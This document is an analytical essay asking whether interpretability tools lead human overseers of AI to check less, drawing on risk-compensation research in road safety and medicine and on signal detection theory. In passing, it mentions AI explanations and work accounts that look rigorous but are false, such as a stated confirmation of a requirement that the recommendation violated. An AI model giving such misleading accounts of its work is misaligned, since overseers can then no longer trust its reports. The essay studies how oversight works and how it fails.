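# Whether interpretability tools lead overseers to relax their vigilance

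## What would it mean for an overseer to relax?

Interpretability tools are methods that show how an AI model reached its output. Developers build them partly to help people catch the model's mistakes. But people could catch fewer mistakes with the tools if seeing an explanation leads them to stop looking for mistakes themselves.

Suppose an AI system reads a CT scan of a patient's head, reports a bleed in the brain and highlights a bright patch as the reason. The radiologist finds the patch convincing and approves the report, but the patch is a harmless calcium deposit. Without the highlight, she might have gone through the whole scan, compared it with an older one and rejected the report, or she might have made the same mistake. We can't tell from her approval alone whether the highlight made her less careful.

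### The tools and the people who use them

In this field, an explanation is whatever reason a tool or the model itself gives a person for an output. It may not match what the model computed. The tools that supply explanations fall into three broad groups.

Some models are simple enough to read. If a formula prices a flat by adding a fixed amount per square metre and another per bathroom, a buyer can see every weight, or coefficient, and redo the calculation. Designers can make larger models partly readable. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, every prediction has to pass through a set of concepts that people can understand and have often chosen in advance. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that such models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts leave something out.

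Most modern models are too large to read, so developers add explanations afterwards. A heat map, like the radiologist's highlighted patch, marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Widely used methods such as SHAP and LIME similarly score parts of the input by their influence. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Language models can also give reasons in words, either as a written justification or as a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. This text is easy to read but hard to verify. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that an account of how an AI did its work can look rigorous whether or not the work was sound.

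The remaining group of methods analyses a network's internals. Researchers examine activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They may train a probe, a small classifier that detects whether the activations carry particular information, or trace a circuit, the set of components behind a particular behaviour. They can then alter a component to see whether the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues regard this as the strongest evidence about how a model works, but also as resource-intensive and often incomplete. The incompleteness matters for oversight because it can limit a tool's coverage, the share of a model's possible failures that the tool could reveal. If a tool with low coverage finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

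An overseer is a person or body that can accept, correct or stop an AI system's outputs or deployment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which uses head scans as one of its examples, divides oversight into layers according to what the overseer watches and can change. The radiologist judges the output for one patient at a time. A specialist examines the model itself, through its record over many cases or its internals, and can call for retraining. An organisation, such as a hospital committee, an AI company or a regulator, decides whether anyone may use the system and for what. In the paper's head-scan example, a radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients.

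Heat maps and written reasons mostly reach the overseer who judges single outputs, while analysis of internals mostly reaches specialists, whose conclusions then go to the organisation. A careless specialist or committee can put every patient whose scan goes through the system at risk, whereas a careless radiologist can harm the patient whose scan she is reading. Evidence about one kind of overseer therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

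### Relying, checking and being misled

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong AI output and "underreliance" to mean rejecting a correct one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use "overreliance" more widely, to include handing a decision to a system that should not have it. Both papers treat overreliance as behavior, not a feeling. Reliance is also separate from trust, since a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

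Vigilance is the attention and independent checking that an overseer gives to a system. It concerns how the overseer reached a decision, whereas overreliance concerns how the decision turned out. A radiologist who approves all of a system's reports unread is not vigilant, but she does not overrely on days when every report is right. She can also overrely without relaxing, if she studies the whole scan and still accepts a report that mistakes calcium for blood.

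At least four different things could lie behind her approval of the calcium patch.

One is risk compensation, which means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. The idea comes from research on safety measures such as seat belts. The study *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* defines it as a pair of behaviours in which one lowers a risk and leads to another that raises it. Here the radiologist would skip the rest of the scan because the highlight makes a mistake seem less likely. The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour. If a tool is expected to prevent ten errors but prevents only six because people check less, the offset is 40%. An offset below 100% still leaves people safer than they were without the measure.

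Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other evidence. A bare message reading "bleed detected" could produce it, without an explanation or any sense of protection. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two resulting errors. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as the radiologist did, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the system raised no alert.

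*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes automation complacency as monitoring a system less often than one should, typically because other work competes for attention. The radiologist, for example, might have forty more scans waiting. Researchers disagree about whether complacency is distinct from automation bias, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) treats the two terms as interchangeable. The distinction seems worth keeping for interpretability tools, because a lighter workload might cure complacency without making overseers less inclined to follow the recommendation.

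Finally, she may have given the case as much attention as ever and been misled by a false explanation. Chen and colleagues created such explanations for an experiment, stating that the AI had confirmed a requirement that its recommendation violated. An overseer who believes such a statement may need a truthful explanation more than a reminder to concentrate.

Only risk compensation depends on the overseer feeling safer. If overseers in an experiment accept more wrong outputs, that result is compatible with all four. It supports risk compensation in particular only if the experiment also shows that they checked less because they felt safer.

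### Why acceptance rates cannot settle the question

The obvious test, counting how often people accept a model's outputs with and without explanations, gives results that are hard to interpret. In an invented example, a reviewer accepts 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 55% with them. The AI is right 90% of the time, so 1,000 outputs contain 900 right ones and 100 wrong ones. The last column of the table adds a different explanation, also invented, that helps the reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones.

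| Invented figures, per 1,000 outputs | No explanations | Explanations | More informative explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 720 | 810 | 846 |
| Right outputs rejected | 180 | 90 | 54 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 60 | 45 | 81 |
| All outputs accepted | 760 | 865 | 865 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 855 | 927 |

The acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Both raise it from 76% to 86.5%, but overseers accept 55 wrong outputs with one kind and 19 with the other.

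Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about how people tell signal from noise, offers a way to separate the two cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is how different right and wrong outputs look to the reviewer. When d′ is zero, they look the same, so the reviewer accepts both at the same rate. The second is the threshold, or criterion, which is how good an output has to look before the reviewer accepts it.

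To calculate d′, one converts each acceptance rate into a position on the standard bell curve and subtracts. Without explanations, 80% corresponds to 0.842 and 40% to −0.253, which gives a d′ of about 1.10. With the first kind of explanation, 90% corresponds to 1.282 and 55% to 0.126, which gives a d′ of about 1.16. The reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong has barely changed, but the threshold, which is minus the average of the two positions, has fallen from about −0.29 to −0.70, meaning that the reviewer accepts more readily. The more informative explanations would raise d′ to about 2.43 and leave the threshold at −0.34, close to its value without explanations.

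Accuracy is not a reliable guide either. In the example, correct decisions rise from 78% to 85.5% even though the share of errors that the reviewer misses rises from 40% to 55%. Most outputs are right, so a reviewer who accepts more of everything accepts 90 more right outputs and only 15 more wrong ones. The signal-detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies the same more generally. Accepting AI outputs more readily improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when it is less accurate. For the invented reviewer, the change lowers accuracy if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. If the AI were right only half the time, correct decisions would fall from 70% to 67.5%.

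Experiments have produced this pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that fuller displays made people more willing to follow advice on used-car prices but no better at spotting bad advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required in a word puzzle, while their accuracy stayed much the same. But the threshold does not always fall. When Chen and colleagues used language models as overseers, longer accounts of the work made some of the models reject more correct answers.

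The usual calculation of d′ in signal detection theory assumes that a reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, which may not hold. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead measures lost payoff, separating the part due to relying too much or too little on the AI from the part due to poor discrimination between right and wrong outputs. Neither approach measures how much checking the reviewer did.

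### Three claims to test

The worry that interpretability tools make overseers relax contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**People accept more wrong outputs.** This is the easiest claim to test. Researchers need outputs whose correctness they already know, a comparison group without explanations, and separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. The invented reviewer relaxes in this sense, accepting 55 wrong outputs instead of 40.

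**People check less.** The invented figures don't show whether this happened. The reviewer may have examined each output for as long as before but applied a lower standard. Inferring lost vigilance from missed errors is also circular, an objection that Merritt and colleagues raise against some definitions of complacency. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice even though they had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. It is better to measure checking directly, by recording where people look, which records they open, and how often they test an output for themselves. Time alone is ambiguous, since a good explanation might let someone check just as thoroughly in half the time.

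**Oversight as a whole becomes less safe.** Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the harm each mistake does matters as much as the number of mistakes. In the invented example, explanations prevent 90 wrongful rejections but lead to 15 more missed errors. They do more harm than good if a missed error is more than six times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, which is plausible in medicine but less so in film recommendations. The formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise combines how common errors are with how bad each kind of mistake is.

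Safety also depends on what the other overseers do. A specialist with the same tool might find the fault that makes the model confuse calcium with blood, and have it corrected before any radiologist sees another report with that error. The whole system could then become safer even though each radiologist checks less. Or the hospital might decide that a model that explains its output no longer needs a second reader, and patients could be worse off even if every radiologist is as careful as before.

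## What does risk-compensation theory say?

Gibson and Crooks described risk compensation among drivers in 1938. They wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how quickly they could stop and would leave only the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes them in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the theories that followed. The best known are those of the economist Sam Peltzman and the psychologist Gerald Wilde. Both predict that drivers give up some of the safety that engineers provide, but Peltzman leaves open how much, while Wilde expects them to give up nearly all of it.

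### Peltzman: protection makes risk cheaper

In the 1960s the United States began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that this regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Other researchers dispute the finding, but the theory behind it could be right even if the finding is wrong.

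Peltzman assumes that drivers want to stay alive but also want what he called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity raises the probability of dying, and he treats that increase as its price. A seat belt lowers this price by making a crash less likely to kill the driver. Drivers then choose more intensity, as shoppers buy more coffee when it gets cheaper. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) argued that regulation had lowered the real cost of an accident and so prompted drivers to respond in ways that offset the regulation.

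Peltzman's theory does not determine whether drivers end up in more or less danger than before. David Henderson, an economist who took Peltzman's courses, explains on Econlib that the theory applies the law of demand. That law implies that people buy more of a thing when its price falls, but not that they spend more on it in total. Suppose, for simplicity, that a driver's risk of death is the price of driving intensity multiplied by the amount of it. If a device lowers the price by 20% and the driver responds with 10% more intensity, the risk is 0.8 × 1.1, or 88% of what it was. The driver would need 25% more intensity to return to the old risk.

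Henderson also recalls arguing, at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, that more intense driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. Time saved by overseers is a benefit too. If a highlight helps a radiologist read scans faster, her patients may wait less, and that gain should be weighed against any errors she misses.

### Wilde: people hold to a target level of risk

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) makes the much stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on people's target level of risk. This is the amount of risk they accept in exchange for what an activity gives them. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target. If the perceived risk is below the target, they speed up or pay less attention until the two match. Their combined actions produce the accident rate, which in turn affects how risky driving seems to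 them.

Homeostasis is a system's way of holding some quantity steady. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis to a thermostat. A cold day makes the heating run more, but only a new setting changes the average temperature of the house. In the same way, a safer car would reduce accidents only until drivers adjusted to it, and a lasting reduction would require a lower target level of risk.

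Wilde names four costs and benefits that set the target. The examples for overseers in the table are an extension of his scheme.

| What people weigh | Effect on the target | Driver | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of risky behaviour | Raise it | Arriving sooner | Finishing the queue sooner |
| Costs of risky behaviour | Lower it | Fines and repair bills | Blame for a missed error |
| Benefits of safe behaviour | Lower it | Cheaper insurance | Credit for catching an error |
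| Costs of safe behaviour | Raise it | A longer journey | Time spent on independent checks |

Even on Wilde's theory, an interpretability tool could make oversight safer for good if it makes checking easier. Some tools do this, for instance by taking the radiologist straight to the part of the scan that she needs to compare with an older one. Safe behaviour then takes less effort, which could lower her target level of risk.

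Wilde's theory predicts that the rate of traffic accidents stays constant per hour on the road, not per kilometre. Suppose a radiologist reads 10 scans an hour and misses an error in one scan out of 50. With a new tool, she misses an error in one out of 100 but reads 20 scans an hour. She still misses one error every five hours, as Wilde would predict, but the risk to each patient has halved.

The theory's main weakness is that it is hard to test. Vrolix reports the objection that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their targets or how researchers could measure them. Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, relays a sharper version from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. If the number of accidents stays the same, the theory's defenders can conclude that the target did not change, and if it falls, they can conclude that the target must have fallen. Hoyes et al.,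 in *Risk homeostasis theory*, add that quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not assign at random, can never show whether individuals have a target.

Peltzman's theory does not require people to have a target level of risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, a pattern in what people do, from homeostasis, one proposed psychological explanation for it. People can compensate without any tendency towards homeostasis, so evidence that overseers check less when they have a tool would not show that Wilde was right.

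### Partial, full and more than full offset

The offset puts a number on the disagreement. In an invented example, engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 20% if drivers behave as before, but deaths fall by only 12%. The offset is 8/20, or 40%. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) writes the relationship as

actual change = (1 + *f*) × expected change

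where *f* stands for the users' response. Here *f* is −0.4, and the offset is the same number with its sign reversed.

This offset is partial. If deaths had not changed, the offset would have been full, or 100%, which is roughly what Wilde predicts in the long run. If deaths had risen by 4%, it would have been 120%. An offset above 100% means that people would have been better off without the device. The offset can also be negative if a safety measure makes people more careful. For example, fastening a seat belt might remind drivers that they could crash.

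An offset of more than 100% is a particular danger when a measure feels more protective than it is. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which safety falls whenever people's sense of safety grows faster than their actual safety. An interpretability tool with low coverage could have this effect if its explanations were convincing. Suppose the tool would prevent one missed error per thousand scans if the radiologist checked as carefully as before, but she relaxes and misses two more per thousand. The offset is then 200%, even though she has relaxed only slightly.

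The size of an offset does not show why people changed their behaviour, so Science Serving Society's chapter uses the neutral term "human behavior feedback" rather than "risk compensation", which implies an explanation.

### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund reviewed the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety by taking more risks. He proposed four conditions for judging whether they will do so. As Vrolix and Masliah summarise them, people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if they do not notice it, it does not affect them, they have no motive to change their behaviour, or they are not free to change it.

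**Visibility.** Most drivers never think about the steel beams inside their car doors, and Science Serving Society's chapter reports no known case in which road users responded measurably to a change they could not see. Most interpretability tools meet this visibility condition easily. A heat map, for example, is useless unless the overseer sees it. The exception is work that specialists do out of sight. If they find and repair the fault that makes a model confuse calcium with blood, the radiologist may never hear about it, in which case she has no reason to relax.

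A measure can affect people by changing the task or by changing how risky the task seems. A highlighted patch on a scan changes the task by drawing the radiologist's eye, but it changes the perceived risk only if she believes that it makes a mistake less likely. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) points out that the hypothesis has testable implications only for people who think their risk has changed, so a radiologist who ignores heat maps can't count as evidence against it. An exhausted radiologist who has stopped caring about mistakes isn't evidence for the hypothesis either, because *Give PrEP a chance* classes that kind of indifference as disinhibition, not risk compensation.

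Overseers have a motive to check less, because every check they skip saves time. How much time they can save depends on how much they were checking before. Vrolix reports that Elvik expects people to adapt more to a safety measure if they were already taking extra care because of the danger it reduces. A radiologist who double-checks a model's reports because they come without explanations can drop many checks once explanations are added, but one who already approves every report unread has no checks to drop.

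Elvik also expects people to adapt more to measures that make accidents less likely, such as antilock brakes, than to measures that make injuries less severe, such as airbags. Interpretability tools are more like antilock brakes, since they are meant to make missed errors rarer rather than less harmful. In this respect, the familiar comparison with seat belts, which make injuries less severe, may understate the risk that overseers will relax.

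Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that people need both a motive and the opportunity to change their behaviour. Drivers have plenty of opportunity, since the police cannot enforce every traffic law. Overseers often have less. For example, a hospital could require radiologists to record their own reading before the tool's highlight appears, and to open the patient's older scan every time. Such rules limit compensation, but they control actions better than attention, since a radiologist can open the older scan and barely look at it.

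Specialists who decide for themselves which parts of a model to examine have more freedom than overseers who follow fixed procedures, and so does a company that can choose how risky a system to deploy. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about overseers who set their own procedures.

### Where the seat-belt analogy strains

The offset is harder to define for an interpretability tool than for a seat belt. A seat belt protects drivers even if they never think about it, so its expected benefit is what would happen if they behaved exactly as before. An interpretability tool gives overseers information, which helps only if they use it. A radiologist who behaved exactly as before would ignore the heat map and get no benefit from it. Researchers therefore have to choose another baseline, such as a radiologist who uses the heat map and still does all her earlier checks, and the size of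 the offset will depend on that choice.

Information can also make it sensible to check less. If an explanation reliably shows which outputs are sound, a radiologist can spend less time on those and more on the doubtful ones. She might then check less overall and still catch more errors. A driver who speeds up after fastening a seat belt gets no comparable benefit, because the belt gives no information about which roads are safe.

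Measures that inform drivers are a closer parallel to interpretability tools, and they do not always make people more careful. Science Serving Society's chapter describes traffic lights in Israel whose green light blinked for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers that it was about to change. Researchers concluded that crashes increased. The chapter suggests that some drivers may have used the warning to try to get through the junction before the light changed. In a driving-simulator experiment, *Information, assessment, or decision* found that feedback alone had a limited effect on speed and following distance. It suggests that drivers could already recognise the risks but often considered them acceptable. Overseers may differ from drivers, because a mistake in a model's output can be much harder to recognise than a car that is too close.

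The analogy is also imperfect because an overseer seldom suffers the harm from an error she misses. In Peltzman's theory, drivers limit the risks they take because they might die. A radiologist who misses a bleed harms the patient rather than herself, so her reasons to be careful are conscience, professional pride and the prospect of blame. An explanation might make her worry less about blame if she expects colleagues to excuse a mistake for which the system gave a plausible reason.

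Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, which arises when people can shift the losses from their carelessness onto someone else. Insurance is the standard example. Traynor's *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* describes how safety rules can create moral hazard by reducing the user's own loss from an accident, although studies disagree about whether other people then suffer more harm. Peltzman thought some of the danger had moved from drivers to pedestrians. The patient's position is similar to the pedestrian's, but a good tool protects the patient directly, whereas a driver's seat belt does nothing for people on foot.

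Overseers may also learn too little about their mistakes for Wilde's feedback to work. Drivers learn from near misses and accidents that they have become careless, but a radiologist may never find out that she approved a wrong report, especially if another hospital treats the patient later. The ILO Encyclopaedia's account allows for a lasting gap between actual and target risk when people consistently misjudge the risk. Overseers who trust a tool too much and rarely hear about missed errors could therefore take more risk than they intend for years.

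## Do people really take more risks when they are better protected?

Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually all the benefits of American safety regulation. His conclusion depended on an estimate of how many people would have died without the regulation, which he based on trends in road deaths and on economic and other conditions. In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant compared this estimate with the actual death toll and couldn't find any benefit.

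According to Econlib, Peltzman found that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians and motorcyclists. A seat belt cannot directly harm a pedestrian, so he inferred that drivers had become more reckless. That inference holds only if his estimate was sound and nothing else, such as an increase in motorcycling, had raised deaths outside cars.

Other researchers soon disputed the estimate. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined the assumptions, model and data and called the conclusions unwarranted. Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation, so there is little reason to trust its estimate of what later death rates would have been without regulation. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer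 data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found an offset, but one much smaller than the engineering benefit of the safety devices.

Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. That fairly describes Crandall and Graham, but Robertson wrote that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour at all.

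### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws are a better test because they change many people's protection on a known date. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after the province introduced a seat-belt law, and in Nova Scotia, which had none. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and did not change in Nova Scotia.

Lund and Zador compared speeds, following distances, responses to yellow lights and the gaps drivers accepted when turning across oncoming traffic. These changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers became relatively slower on four-lane expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of changes in deaths and injuries after such laws.

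The conclusion is a little too strong. The study did not measure attention, and people who wear a belt only because the law requires it may not feel much safer. But if drivers offset most of the added protection by taking more risks, a rise of 61 percentage points in belt use should have had some visible effect on their speed or following distance.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav looked at deaths instead of driving habits. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, when about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and about 5,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died outside them. Like Peltzman, they treated deaths outside cars as the sign of riskier driving.

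Cohen and Einav first found that states with higher belt use had more deaths outside cars, which seemed to support him. But those states also had more deaths inside cars, more likely because people buckle up where driving is dangerous than because belts were killing the people who wore them. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, and then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. Laws that let police stop drivers just for being unbelted raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws by about 11. The table shows the change in deaths per mile driven that their estimates imply for a 10% rise in belt use (for example, from 50% of people to 55%).

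| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing different states | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Comparing each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Using only changes produced by the laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

The apparent compensation disappeared once the method accounted for why people wear seat belts. The final estimate for deaths outside cars is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 2.6% to a rise of about 1.9%, so a modest amount of compensation is still possible.

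Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Federal officials estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav put the figure at roughly 1,500 to 3,000. If riskier driving explained the whole shortfall, it would have cancelled 46% to 73% of the expected benefit. But riskier driving should also have killed more people outside cars, and Cohen and Einav found no clear increase in those deaths. The official estimate may have been too high. The last people to start wearing belts may also differ from those who already wore them.

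Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the results and added 22 years of data. They found that the stricter laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside cars, and most of their estimates showed no effect on deaths outside. But when they gave larger states more weight, switching from a weaker law to a stricter one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis. They note that this pattern is consistent with risk compensation, though it depends on the choice of method.

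### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They did well on test tracks, and an analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested whether anti-lock brakes reduced accidents in real traffic. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cabs. From 1981 to 1983, the two groups had similar overall accident rates but different kinds of accidents.

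The researchers also studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes, and identified six ways drivers compensated, including driving less attentively because they felt safer. This is the road evidence closest to the worry about overseers, since it concerns attention as well as speed. But the behavioural data come from 1985 and 1986, after the accident records end, so they cannot show that inattention cancelled the benefit.

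Later American data suggest another explanation for disappointing results. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, compared crashes the brakes might affect with crashes they could not, such as being hit while stopped. Between 1995 and 2007, cars with anti-lock brakes had 6% fewer crashes than cars without them. They had about as many fatal crashes, because opposing effects roughly cancelled out. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, while fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%.

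Data from the early 1990s showed a 28% increase in cars with anti-lock brakes running off the road. This could be a sign of compensation, if drivers took bends faster because they trusted the brakes. The US road-safety agency tested drivers in a simulator and tracked others on real roads, but found little evidence that the brakes made anyone drive more aggressively. The one significant problem it identified was that owners did not yet know how to use the brakes. For example, a driver might pump the pedal, as drivers did in older cars, which stops the system from working as intended.

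The increase shrank after a public information campaign began in 1995. Kahane and Dang think some drivers may still not understand anti-lock brakes, but they have no convincing explanation for the 9% increase that remains. They also cite Harless and Hoffer, who found that the early increase was almost entirely among drinking drivers. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers with them had 11% fewer.

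Overseers might likewise gain little from an interpretability tool because they misread it, in which case training could help.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, are more confident that drivers compensated. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, about 270 of whom switched to a car with airbags and about 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have either device. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

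The study doesn't provide enough support for that reading. Winston and colleagues had no data on how fast or how carefully anyone drove, so they inferred the change in behaviour from the lack of a safety benefit. Their sample also contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected early airbags to reduce the risk of injury by about 20%, which would mean roughly three fewer such accidents in 16, even if every car had an airbag. A study of this size could easily miss such an effect.

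### Racing drivers and cyclists

The clearest signs of compensation come from motor racing, where taking risks can win races. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) both studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Pope and Tollison, whom Econlib quotes, examined a rule that required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Accidents per race increased after the rule, but the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury".

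Formula One drivers may have offset much more of their protection. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that they drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. It estimated that this fully offset the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

The conclusion drawn from the NASCAR result depends heavily on what researchers count. If they counted only accidents, they would conclude that the restraint had made racing more dangerous. They might miss the change in driving if they looked only at injuries.

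Cyclists usually have less to gain from risk than racing drivers do, and the evidence that helmets lead them to take more risks is weaker. In one experiment, adults who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one. They may have been relying on their helmets, but riding without familiar equipment could also have made them uneasy. Adults who didn't normally wear helmets rode at the same speed either way, so the experiment gave no sign that a helmet makes a new wearer ride faster. A Spanish study of traffic accidents from 1990 to 1999 found no strong evidence that helmet wearers took more risks, but could not rule it out.

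The difference between habitual and new users matters for tests of interpretability tools, because overseers who check more carefully when a familiar tool is unavailable did not necessarily check less when they first received it.

People may also react to someone else's protection. Walker recorded about 2,500 vehicles overtaking him on a bicycle in England and found that they passed 8.5 cm closer when he wore a helmet. The average gap was 1.2 to 1.3 metres. Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that the difference did not affect safety because drivers still left more than a metre, but Walker disagreed. A hospital that drops its second reader once a model explains its output would be reacting in the same way.

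### HIV prevention and face masks

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people take to avoid catching HIV. It works well, but there is some evidence that people who take it use condoms less. The drug still protects them against HIV, but using condoms less exposes them to other sexually transmitted infections, which PrEP does not prevent. Better protection does not always lead people to take more risks. Male circumcision also lowers the risk of HIV in some circumstances, and a review of 15 studies found that circumcised men who have sex with men were no more likely to skip condoms or have multiple partners.

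As with PrEP, a tool that protects against one kind of error may lead overseers to drop a check that also catches other kinds. A single figure for how much of the tool's benefit is offset would not show this. Suppose a heat map reliably exposes one kind of error in head scans, and a radiologist responds by no longer comparing each scan with an older one. She will catch more errors of the kind the heat map covers, but she may miss others that only the comparison would have revealed.

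The question became more urgent during the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials had to decide whether to recommend face masks before much evidence was available. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people kept less distance from each other when a mask was worn. Standing closer raises the risk of infection while the mask lowers it, so the change in distance does not show whether people ended up safer.

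Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) argued that the evidence for risk compensation was weak and that fear of it could delay useful protection. Pless, an injury-prevention researcher, makes the same case about safety measures more generally. Opponents of safety equipment on trains were already warning of risk compensation in the nineteenth century.

The critics are right that it is a poor reason to withhold a measure that probably works just because people might, in theory, respond by taking more risks. If officials wait for proof that nobody will, people go without protection. Similarly, withholding a useful interpretability tool lets errors through.

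### Why researchers still disagree

Some of the disagreement is about which claim is being tested. Winston and colleagues cite O'Neill and Williams (1998) as saying that studies have repeatedly refuted the hypothesis. O'Neill and Williams were attacking risk homeostasis, Wilde's claim that people return to a target level of risk. The seat-belt evidence counts heavily against that claim but is compatible with riskier driving that offsets a small part of the belts' benefit.

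Defenders of risk compensation reply that it appears where people gain from taking risks and are free to take them. Racing drivers meet both conditions, and taxi drivers have at least some reason to hurry. A Newfoundland commuter who wore a belt to avoid a fine may have had little to gain from driving less carefully. This reply is reasonable, but like Wilde's target level of risk, it can explain away any result unless researchers state before the study who would gain from taking more risk, and how.

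Researchers who compare outcomes before and after a safety measure can also mistake the effects of other changes for those of the measure. Kahane and Dang point out, for example, that many car models received anti-lock brakes and airbags at about the same time. Earlier studies that ignored this could have attributed lives saved by the airbags to the brakes, hiding any harm the brakes caused.

People who choose protection also differ from those who do not. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) reported that, in traffic observed on a freeway near Detroit, drivers without belts followed other cars more closely than belted drivers did. Careful people may be more likely to wear belts, so this does not show that belts make people careful. The opposite bias can arise when drivers buckle up because the weather is bad. A hospital that lets radiologists choose whether to use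 a tool would have the same difficulty judging the tool's effect.

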